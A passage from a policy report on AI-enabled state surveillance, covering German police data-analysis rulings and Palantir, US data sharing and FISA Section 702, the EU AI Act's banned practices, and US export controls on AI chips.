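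The judges had explained how legislatures could make the analysis less intrusive, above all by choosing which databases go into it. In *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, Bergemann and Kinz (2026) find it hard to understand why lawmakers have made so little use of this guidance. One likely reason is that police want the broadest data, and a ministry that accepts the strict threshold for using the system does not have to limit the data.

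The threshold may also apply too late. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that the serious interference begins when police merge their files into a permanent pool, before anyone runs a search. The pool holds data on victims and witnesses as well as suspects, and the laws set no limit on how long the data stay in it. This seems right as a matter of risk, because a later government can quickly lower the threshold by vote, and the change takes effect at once if the pool already exists.

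The federal government wants to extend automated analysis to the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. Rohrbach (2026) writes in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* that the draft bills do not stop officers from searching all the data when they are looking for one specific thing, and that they leave questions of discrimination and legal remedies open.

Much of the public argument has been about the supplier. Police computer systems have grown over decades and fit together badly, which makes a finished platform attractive. But Esposito and Egbert (2026), in *Palantir und digitale Souveränität*, warn that a force can become dependent on the company that provides it. Concern about dependence has begun to affect purchases. taz's *Abkehr von Palantir* (November 2026) reported that police in North Rhine-Westphalia were letting their work with Palantir run out and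 moving to software from Celonis, a Munich company. Rath (2026), in *Umstrittene Polizei-Software*, reports that Hesse's interior minister is also open to leaving Palantir but wants the rival product to improve first. Biselli and Kurz (2026), in *Palantirs Geschäfte in Europa*, found many European countries looking for alternatives.

A German supplier would remove the fear that the US government could influence the system or cut it off, but it would not protect a witness whose name is in the pooled data. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026) argue in *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates* that proprietary software changes police work from within, wherever the vendor is based, because it removes bureaucratic delays that also serve as checks. An officer who must ask another department for a file has to give a reason, and a colleague can refuse. Palantir responds that its customers control their own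 data and that its software can restrict access and log every search. Good logs are better than unrecorded phone requests, but they help only if someone independent reads them.

### American rules and the order against silos

In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 limits the linking of government records by requiring a federal agency to get a person's written consent before disclosing their records, unless an exception applies. The broadest exception is for a "routine use", which an agency can create by publishing a notice if the use is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data. The act protects citizens and permanent residents but not most other immigrants.

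In 1988 Congress added rules on computer matching, the automated comparison of two sets of records. Agencies must sign a written agreement and get approval from an internal board. Before they cut off someone's benefits because of a match, they must verify the match independently and give the person a chance to contest it, which is a sensible protection against confusing people who share a surname. But the rules apply mainly to benefits, debts and federal payrolls, and exempt many matches for law enforcement and tax purposes.

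On 20 March 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order on "eliminating information silos". It instructed agency heads to give designated officials full access to unclassified records, share and consolidate data across agencies, and rescind internal rules that hindered this. It also sought unrestricted access to data from state programmes that receive federal money. Its stated purpose was to find waste and fraud. The order could not override statutes, but it made sharing the default within the government, so officials who declined to share data now had to explain why.

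The dispute over tax records shows how quickly data can be put to a new use. In April 2025 the Treasury agreed to help ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, find people using Internal Revenue Service (IRS) records. ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied about 47,000. The tax code permits such disclosures for certain criminal investigations, but the requesting agency must provide the person's address and name the officials personally working on the case. In November 2025 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly blocked further sharing, partly because ICE had named a single official for all 1.28 million requests. In February 2026 she wrote that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times by disclosing addresses when ICE had not provided a valid address for the person. That month, in a separate case, an appeals court declined to block the agreement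 itself.

Health data followed a similar course. In August 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria stopped immigration authorities from using the Medicaid records of the states that had sued. In December he continued to block medical information but allowed them to receive basic details such as immigration status and addresses, which they can use to find people they want to arrest.

ICE has bought software to use such records. In April 2025 it gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a platform for selecting people to arrest, tracking departures and managing deportations. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described another Palantir tool, ELITE, which shows potential targets on a map, opens a file on each person and scores how likely an address is to be current. Some of the addresses came from the health department. The tool combines all the steps of data fusion, from matching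 to ranking, for a purpose that people who applied for health insurance are unlikely to have expected.

### Buying what would need a warrant

Agencies can also buy data from private companies instead of requesting it from another part of the government. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company. But many phone apps also collect location data, which advertising firms and data brokers pass along to contractors that sell it to agencies. The records carry an advertising number instead of a name, but the research on phone traces suggests that this is weak protection. Government lawyers have argued that buying a product on the open market is not a search and so needs no warrant.

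The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2023 that ICE, the border agency and the Secret Service had used commercial location data without completing the privacy assessments that federal law requires. In March 2026 FBI Director Kash Patel told senators that the bureau buys commercially available data. Now that data fusion is cheap, police can no longer credibly argue that a broker's file is too large and messy to reveal much about one person.

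The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would require agencies to get a court order before buying data if they would need one to get the same data from the phone or internet company. It would also bar them from buying data that a vendor obtained by deception or by breaking a website's terms, which could cover Clearview AI's scraped photographs. The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. In November 2026, more than 25 civil society groups were still asking Congress to close the gap, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

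Their letter concerned a larger fight over Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American providers, without a warrant for each target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. They also collect messages between those targets and Americans, and the FBI can search the collection for an American's name. Reformers want the FBI to get a warrant before it runs such a search.

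The authority lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues under a one-year certification that a court approved in March, probably until 17 March 2027. The administration and members of both parties want to restore the law before the new Congress meets. They include two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that supporters hope to attach the extension to the annual defence bill, and that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. Negotiators had not reached an agreement by 18 November.

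The FBI's figures are among the few that measure the effect of limiting searches of linked data. Its searches for Americans in Section 702 data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose 34% to 7,413 in 2025, which the government called a slight increase. Congress wrote the FBI's approval procedures into law in April 2024, but the number had already dropped to 57,094 in 2023, so the bureau's own earlier changes probably explain much of the decline. The FBI evidently managed with far fewer searches, which weakens the claim that a warrant rule would be unworkable. A warrant would still cause delay in urgent cases, and the government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702.

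### What linking can achieve

Governments have serious reasons to link records. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2024 that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year, and a fraudster who gives two agencies conflicting information goes undetected as long as they never compare records. In Germany, the state governments argued that terrorism and organised crime now generate so much data, in so many formats, that officers cannot search it by hand in time. The Constitutional Court accepted that any less intrusive method would be less effective.

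However, a narrow data match can provide much of the benefit. In January 2025, the US Treasury reported that checking payments against Social Security's full death records had prevented or recovered $31 million in five months. This check needs little more than a name, a Social Security number and a date of death, so an agency can run it without data on where people live.

Broad linking can also cost the state tax revenue. Undocumented immigrants paid about $97 billion in American taxes in 2022, according to the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a think tank. Some did so because the IRS had long promised to keep their returns confidential, and people who stop believing that promise have a good reason to stop filing.

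### Data limits against the five questions

Limits on linking and buying data are capability controls. They have an advantage over rules about particular software because they work against both advanced and simple systems. An agency cannot use a better model to find connections in records it does not hold, nor can it apply to them the kind of crude fixed rules that police used in Xinjiang. The thresholds in the German judgment are closer to use controls, since the police may pool the data and need a reason only to search it.

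Agencies can avoid the limits by declaring a new routine use, describing a mass request as many individual investigations, or buying the data. Some AI suppliers have tried to use their contracts to restrict the analysis of purchased data.

Some limits on linking databases hinder legitimate work more than others. A general ban would protect fraudsters and make it harder to trace a kidnapper. A requirement to name the databases and the purpose interferes much less, though it rules out open-ended searches that might occasionally find a terrorist nobody suspected.

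Enforcement is a structural weakness because the state must restrain its own use of the data it holds. Courts in The Hague and Karlsruhe stopped their governments, and American judges have stopped some transfers, but courts usually act after the event. The IRS had handed over its 47,000 addresses more than three months before Kollar-Kotelly's first ruling.

Deleting data afterwards is harder than blocking a transfer, because copies spread and officials remember or act on what they have read. In June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, to use Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. In January 2026 the Justice Department admitted that some of them had shared data through an unapproved outside server. The Social Security Administration could not determine what data they had put on the server or whether it still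 existed.

The evidence that these limits work is mixed. SyRI ended, and the FBI searches for information on far fewer Americans. More German states have powers to analyse police data than before the 2023 ruling, although the new laws may be narrower than the old ones. Hesse would be the best place to test its effect, by comparing how many people's records the state's police analysed each year before and after the ruling, and how many of those people were suspects.

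## The European Union's banned AI practices, 2021 to 2026

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain AI practices in all 27 member states, and has applied since 2 February 2025. These bans work in advance, whereas a court can strike down a scoring system only after a government has set one up and somebody has sued. Most of the Act's other rules on surveillance set conditions for "high-risk" systems, which include many police and border uses of AI.

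### From four bans to a compromise

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 with four bans, two of them on manipulation. The third barred public authorities from scoring people's trustworthiness. The fourth barred police from using AI to identify people in real time in public places. Police could still have done so to find a victim or missing child, prevent an imminent attack, or pursue someone suspected of one of 32 listed types of offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. They would normally have needed advance approval from a judge or an independent authority.

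In June 2023 the European Parliament voted by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a text that banned all live identification in public spaces, by police or shops, without exceptions. The text also banned face scraping, most crime prediction, and emotion recognition by police, border guards, employers and schools. National governments insisted that police needed the exceptions, and in December 2023, after three days of talks, Parliament agreed to restore most of them. In return, it obtained a shorter list of qualifying offences (16 types instead of 32), a higher sentence threshold, and a requirement that police first assess the effect on fundamental rights. It also kept several of its new bans in narrower form.

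*Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) sorts the resulting bans into absolute and relative ones. The ban on live identification by police is clearly relative.

### What each ban requires

Each ban applies only if all its elements are present, as the text in the AI Act Explorer shows.

The ban on social scoring covers AI systems that evaluate people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. It applies only if the score leads to worse treatment that is either out of proportion to the behaviour or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. The ban also covers private companies. A welfare agency that scores applicants on unrelated data such as their origin would break the rule, according to ThePrint's report on the Commission's guidelines. An ordinary credit score, such as SCHUFA's, can be lawful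 if it draws on relevant financial records.

The EU bans the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely" on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Ranking residents' risk of offending by age, nationality and address history alone would therefore be illegal, but a ranking that also used evidence of recent threats might not be. Software that predicts where burglaries will happen is generally outside the ban because it does not assess a person, even if it leads police to patrol the same neighbourhood repeatedly.

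*Face scraping.* The Act forbids AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted collection of pictures from the internet or security cameras, which closely matches Clearview AI's method. The ban applies more clearly to a company that builds such a database than to an officer who searches it. German draft bills would let federal police compare suspects' faces with pictures online, and critics argue that this would in practice require a database of the banned kind.

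*Emotion recognition.* Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions from biometric data such as faces and voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre can't score its staff on how cheerful they sound. A system that detects when a lorry driver is tired is lawful, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state and not an emotion.

The EU bans biometric categorisation systems that infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. The systems that Chinese police requested to detect Uyghurs would fall under this ban if a private company used them in the EU. The ban applies less clearly to police, because it has an exception for "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement".

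Article 5 bans only the use of live identification systems, while for the other five practices it also bans selling the system or putting it into service. A company can therefore legally sell a live facial recognition system to a European police force that cannot legally use it.

### A robbery suspect at the station

Suppose that police are looking for a man suspected of armed robbery, and an informant says he will pass through the main railway station within two days. The Act permits live identification for three purposes:

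- searching for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding someone suspected of one of 16 listed types of offence, if the national maximum sentence is at least four years

Armed robbery is on the list of offences, but police can use live identification to find a suspect only if the member state has passed a law allowing it for that purpose and that offence.

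Where such a law exists, the police first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. They then send a reasoned request to a judge or an independent authority, whose decision is binding. The judge or authority can approve only what is strictly necessary, which here might mean searching for one person's face at one station for two days.

If the informant rings to say that the man will arrive in twenty minutes, the police can start at once, provided that they request authorisation within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. Article 5 has no rule for an arrest made before the refusal, so its validity would depend on national law. Officers also cannot arrest the man based only on an alert. Afterwards, the police must notify two supervisory authorities, which report to the Commission each year.

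A search for one face produces hardly any false alerts. The British tests found about one false match per 60 million comparisons. At that rate, cameras that scanned 100,000 travellers a day would raise one false alert in 600 days when searching for one face, and about 17 a day with a watchlist of 10,000 pictures. The cameras scan every traveller in both cases, so the rule protects people from mistaken stops much better than from being scanned.

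Article 5 allows police to use live facial recognition only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". This seems to rule out the British practice of parking a van on a shopping street to scan passers-by against a long list of people wanted for all kinds of offences. It certainly rules out using the technology to check on registered sex offenders who are not suspected of anything.

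### The lighter rule for searching footage later

If the robber has already left the station, police can run a frame from its cameras through a database. The Act treats this retrospective search as high-risk, not banned:

| | Live identification | Retrospective search |
|---|---|---|
| Offences | 16 listed types, maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
| Who approves | Judge or independent authority | Judge or administrative authority |
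| Deadline | Before use; within 24 hours of starting if urgent | Before use or within 48 hours |
| Main exemption | None | First identification of a suspect from facts linked to the offence |
| In force | February 2025 | December 2027 |

The exemption is large, since police usually run a retrospective search to put a name to an unknown face. They may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, the threat of one or a missing person, but the database they search can include nearly everybody. According to Trojánek (2026), in *Kamer analyzujících obličeje v Česku přibývá*, Czech police identify people with a database of all the country's identity card and passport photographs. He also describes a chain of tobacco shops that scans customers' faces to target advertising and a music festival that recognises visitors to prevent ticket fraud. The ban on live identification applies only to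 law enforcement, so critics of such businesses have to rely mainly on data protection law.

Whether the rule on live identification applies therefore depends on how soon a search counts as retrospective. The Act defines live identification as happening "without a significant delay" and includes short delays so that police cannot avoid the rule by waiting a minute. Under the Commission's guidelines, a delay is significant once the person has probably left the place. Police who photograph a crowd and get the names while people are still there are using live identification, even if they send the pictures to a laboratory first.

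### Social scoring and China's social credit system

European politicians often explained the ban on social scoring by pointing to China's social credit system. Jeremy Daum, a Yale legal scholar who translates Chinese legislation, has argued for years that China has no single national score for each citizen, although many people believed that a computer assigned one. Vincent Brussee of MERICS, a German institute for research on China, called the system "actually quite boring" in *Foreign Policy* in 2021. That year, he and his MERICS colleague Katja Drinhausen found that it was fragmented and aimed mainly at companies.

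China's social credit system is mostly a collection of government records and blacklists. The best-known blacklist is a court list of people who could pay a court-ordered debt but have not. They cannot buy plane or high-speed train tickets, or make some other purchases, until they pay. In 2018 the authorities blocked about 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets. The investigative journalist Liu Hu found that he could not book a flight after he lost a defamation case.

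Some Chinese cities have also run points schemes. In Rongcheng, on the east coast, residents started with 1,000 points and gained or lost them for conduct such as volunteering or traffic offences. China's economic planning agency said in 2019 that cities could use personal scores to reward people but not to punish them. In 2020 the State Council, China's cabinet, told agencies that penalties had to be proportionate and have a legal basis, and a national list of permitted penalties followed. In March 2025 the Communist Party and the State Council issued a policy document that keeps this approach but also calls for unified rules and records that cover all kinds of organisations and people.

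If the EU's ban applied in China, it would probably miss most of this. Although a travel ban for an unpaid debt looks like worse treatment in an unrelated context, a clerk can run the court list by looking up names, with no AI and no score. Rongcheng's points came from a fixed table of rewards and deductions, and the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. For the same reason, the ban might have missed the crude rules that selected people for detention in Xinjiang. It might also have missed the Dutch system SyRI if officials had written its decision tree by hand.

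The ban is still useful because a European insurer or welfare office is more likely to buy a machine-learning score than to copy Rongcheng's system. Its weakness as a protection against social control is that it depends on the technique used, even though a person barred from a train suffers equally whether the decision came from a neural network or a spreadsheet.

### National security, borders and exports

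The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an intelligence agency or a private contractor. If police use the same system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies. Governments initially decide what counts as national security, and a government worried about its opponents has a reason to define it broadly. However, EU judges have held in earlier cases that merely invoking national security does not free a state from EU law.

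Migrants get less protection than employees. The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools, so border guards may use software intended to detect lies from a traveller's face. The EU funded trials of one such system, iBorderCtrl, which ended in 2019. The ban on live identification covers only publicly accessible spaces, which do not include border control areas. Systems that assess whether a traveller poses a security or migration risk must meet the rules for high-risk systems, but the EU's own large migration databases have until the end of 2030 to comply.

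The Act's clearest omission is exports. It covers providers, wherever they are based, who place systems on the market or put them into service "in the Union" (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It bars a Dutch company from selling emotion recognition to a Dutch school, but not from selling the same program to a police academy in China. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that companies from France, Sweden and the Netherlands had sold surveillance tools to Chinese public bodies. Parliament's 2023 text would have banned companies based in the EU from supplying prohibited systems abroad. The negotiators dropped that clause, which leaves such sales to the EU's narrower export rules on covert surveillance.

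### Facial recognition and Budapest Pride

Hungary was the first serious test of the ban. In March 2025 its parliament changed three laws, which together let police prohibit Pride marches, fine attendees and use automated facial recognition for any infraction, an offence less serious than a crime. A coalition of Hungarian rights groups said the obvious purpose was to frighten people away, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026).

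Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* reports that the Commission replied that legality would depend on whether police used the software live or retrospectively. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, thought Hungary's law appeared to allow live use and so clearly fell under the ban. AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, pointed out that prosecuting minor offences is not among the permitted purposes. But the ban would not apply if police identified marchers only the next day, and the rules on retrospective searches were not yet in force. This gap is the weakest point in the scheme, because people who expect to be fined later have nearly as much reason to stay at home as people who expect police to stop them at the march.

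In September 2025, before a march in Pécs, three organisations asked the Commission to start infringement proceedings against Hungary (ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025)). They also wanted it to ask the EU's highest court to suspend the Hungarian rules during the case (EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary*). The Commission does not appear to have started a case under the AI Act.

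About 250,000 people attended Budapest Pride in June 2025 despite the prohibition, and police did not intervene (Robson, 2026, *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures*). The dispute ended mainly through politics. Viktor Orbán lost power in 2026, and that year's march went ahead without restrictions. In October, parliament voted by 139 to 51 to repeal parts of the 2021 child protection law that the prohibition relied on (Bayer, 2026, *Kurswechsel in Ungarn*). The EU's highest court had already found a central provision of that law illegal in April, on grounds other than the AI Act. The facial recognition power was still in force in June 2026, according to HVG, and it is unclear whether parliament has repealed it since.

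### Guidelines, fines and the 2026 amendments

The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. The guidelines are not binding and, according to Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), run to well over 100 pages. Translations into all the EU's official languages came only on 29 July, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

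A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined, including the police, who are the main group restricted by the ban on live identification. As of early December 2026, no one seems to have been fined under Article 5 for a surveillance practice.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a simplification package, the Digital Omnibus. Its text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left all the surveillance bans unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent and on those that produce child sexual abuse material. These have applied since 2 December. They bind providers whose systems foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards, even if the systems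 were not intended for that purpose. The surveillance bans have no equivalent rule, so a company whose general face-matching software is easy to abuse has no duty under Article 5 to prevent that abuse.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules for uses such as policing and migration by 16 months (*Digital Omnibus on AI*). Lawmakers cited late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. Until December 2027, police can therefore search footage without the approval the Act will require, although national law and data protection law still apply.

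The amendments gave the Commission's AI Office power to inspect premises and impose fines, but mainly over companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model and over very large online platforms. They exclude systems provided by police and border authorities. An authority in the same country therefore still enforces the Act against a national police force, though the Act requires that authority to be as independent as a data protection regulator.

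### Objections from police, industry and rights groups

Police and interior ministries objected to Parliament's full ban because live identification could find a kidnapped child or a terrorist in time. The final Act allows both uses. The remaining drawback is that police cannot use live identification to find suspects wanted for lesser offences, though they can still catch them in slower ways. Such suspects account for some of the arrests that London's police make with live cameras. It is unknown how many of London's live-camera arrests the Act would have permitted, because the published totals are not broken down by the Act's list of offences.

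Technology companies complained that the terms were vague and the guidance was late. They were right about the guidance, since businesses had to stop the illegal practices two days before the Commission explained what they were. The delay did limited harm because authorities could not impose fines until August 2025. The meaning of words such as "solely" and "unrelated" remains uncertain, but companies could more easily design around more precise wording.

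Rights groups raise a more troubling objection, that by listing exceptions the EU gave governments a template for legalising live facial recognition in countries where police had no clear power to use it. Defenders reply that the Act authorises nothing, since police can use the technology only if their national parliament passes a law allowing it, and parliaments can set stricter rules or refuse. They are right about the law, but a minister who wants the technology can now present it as something the EU allows. Once the cameras are installed, a future government can expand their use just by widening the national list of offences up to the Act's limit. Even so, that limit is worth having because no national parliament can remove it alone. It gave Hungary's rights groups an argument that Orbán's majority could not remove by changing national law.

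### Promises beyond the EU

UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is the broadest international commitment, but also the weakest. The 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, including China and Russia, supported its adoption in November 2021. It states, without exceptions, that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", but nobody enforces this. China could support the recommendation without changing any of its systems, partly because the text doesn't define mass surveillance.

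The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States signed on the first day. The convention requires states to protect privacy and equality and to provide remedies, but it lists no banned practices and only calls on governments to consider whether some uses need a ban. States do not have to apply it to national security activities and can choose how far to apply its detailed duties to private companies. Among these agreements, only the AI Act combines specific bans with fines.

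### EU bans against the five questions

Article 5 is partly a capability control, because it takes scraping tools, workplace emotion-recognition systems and certain scoring systems off the European market. It is only a use control for live identification, so the cameras and software stay in place.

Governments can avoid the bans by delaying a search until it counts as retrospective, by classifying an operation as national security, or by writing simple rules instead of training a model. Companies can still sell the banned systems outside the EU.

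The bans prevent few legitimate uses. Police lose broad watchlists and spontaneous scanning but keep the most urgent searches. The ban on emotion recognition probably deprives employers of little, since there is only poor evidence that software can detect feelings from a face.

National authorities enforce the bans on their own country's police. If they fail to, the Commission can take the government to court, though it was reluctant to do so over Pride. Individuals can also complain, but only if they find out what happened to them.

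The best example of the bans having an effect is at Prague airport, where Czech police switched off a live facial recognition system in 2025 after campaigners argued that it broke the Act. However, a single airport is limited evidence about a law that covers 450 million people. The annual reports on live identification should eventually show how many requests judges received and refused. Similar figures for retrospective searches will matter more, because police will probably run most of their searches retrospectively.

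## Export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

The EU's bans apply to authorities inside the Union. A government that wants to restrain another country's police has to withhold something they need, and since October 2022 the United States has tried to withhold advanced AI chips from China. Developers use these processors, most of them designed by the US company Nvidia, to train and run large AI models.

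Chips are easier to control than the models and training data that SIPRI examined, because chips are physical objects that officials can count. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that one of its Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). There are also few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the densest circuits.

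### The thresholds of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, justified its first chip rule mainly on military grounds such as nuclear weapons design, but it also cited surveillance. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) accused China of using AI surveillance tools "without regard for basic human rights to monitor, track, and surveil citizens". BIS would refuse most licence applications by default, partly in the interest of "promoting the observance of human rights throughout the world".

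The rule also tightened the restrictions on 28 organisations already on the Entity List. They now needed a licence for many foreign-made chips produced with American technology. The 28 included Dahua, SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, but not Hikvision, the largest camera maker.

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The 2022 rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with versions for China that calculated as fast but exchanged data with other chips more slowly.

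In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection speed, the parameter around which Nvidia had designed its Chinese products, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. For chips meant for data centres, the main limits became:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more.

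A lower tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. A 400-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 2,400 has a density of 6 and is covered by the main limits. An 800-square-millimetre chip with the same TPP has a density of 3 and falls in the lower tier. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, just below the lower tier's thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2.

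The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) aimed the new limits at chips "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", Export Compliance Daily reported. The H20 was poor at training, but its fast memory made it good at running finished models, and an agency that reads people's messages mostly needs to run models. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) still listed surveillance among the reasons for the controls. But chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800 are exempt if the maker does not design or market them for data centres, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China’s Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. This exempts the processors inside cameras.

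### From a worldwide rule to sales of the H200

In the last days of the Biden administration, in January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the licensing system to the whole world through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The framework also controlled the parameters of certain advanced models that their makers had not released. BIS listed human rights abuses among the dangers, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

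After industry and allied governments protested against the diffusion rule, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. Companies headquartered in China still need a licence for advanced chips, even at sites abroad, under an older requirement that dates from November 2023. BIS had to restate this requirement in May 2026 (Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*).

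US policy on direct chip sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 the government began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20 chip, a restriction that cost the company $5.5 billion. By August it had agreed to allow sales in return for a share of the revenue. In December President Trump approved sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip, in return for a 25% share.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the H200 decision into its licensing policy the next month. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's. A seller may ship to China and Macau no more than half as many units as it ships to American customers,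 and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. The buyer must keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely, and the applicant must list remote users in China and seven other places.

In its explanation, BIS discussed American leadership in AI and supplies for American customers but did not mention surveillance or human rights. The checks on remote users should keep out firms on the Entity List, but they might let through a Chinese police force that is not on it. Chinese demand may matter more than the conditions. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that Chinese buyers have avoided American chips even where licences exist.

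### Rented computing and smuggled servers

A company can use a chip without importing it by renting time in a foreign data centre. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (October 2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, put the computing power China rents abroad in 2026 at the equivalent of one million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip in 2022. It forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

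On 19 November 2026, BIS issued a rule restricting remote access to GPUs. It requires a licence for advanced chips if the seller knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS adds together the computing power of data centres that share work over a network. Data centres already serving such customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also formally repeals most of the diffusion rule and requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for qualifying American companies there.

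BIS chose these five countries because of what it called a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). In May 2025 Huang had seen no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips to China. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips.

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be about a million H100s. Part of the evidence is that China reports importing 75 times more Taiwanese server equipment by value than Taiwan reports sending there. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first shipped them, so the gap shows that servers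 travel through other countries, but it includes ordinary servers, which are legal. Prices are better evidence, because shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far too much for an ordinary server.

The November rule had quick effects. Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks suspended loans for related data centres. But Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

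### How much computing surveillance needs

Whether chip controls can restrain surveillance depends on how many chips surveillance requires. A rough calculation is enough, because the computing needed for different surveillance tasks varies by factors of thousands. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Software might use 40% of that capacity, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day.

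A training run of 10²⁶ operations, a plausible size for a frontier model, would take 2.9 million chip-days, or about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days.

*Reading a population's messages.* A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it reads. If 100 million people each write 50 messages a day, and each message is 20 tokens long, they produce 10¹¹ tokens a day. A model with 10 billion parameters would need about 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 2 × 10²¹ operations a day to read them.

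A typical face recognition network uses about 25 billion operations to turn a face into a template for matching, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a day for 10 million faces.

| Task | Operations | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model in 100 days | 10²⁶ in total | 29,000 |
| Read 100 million people's messages, 100-billion-parameter model | 2 × 10²² a day | 580 |
| The same, 10-billion-parameter model | 2 × 10²¹ a day | 58 |
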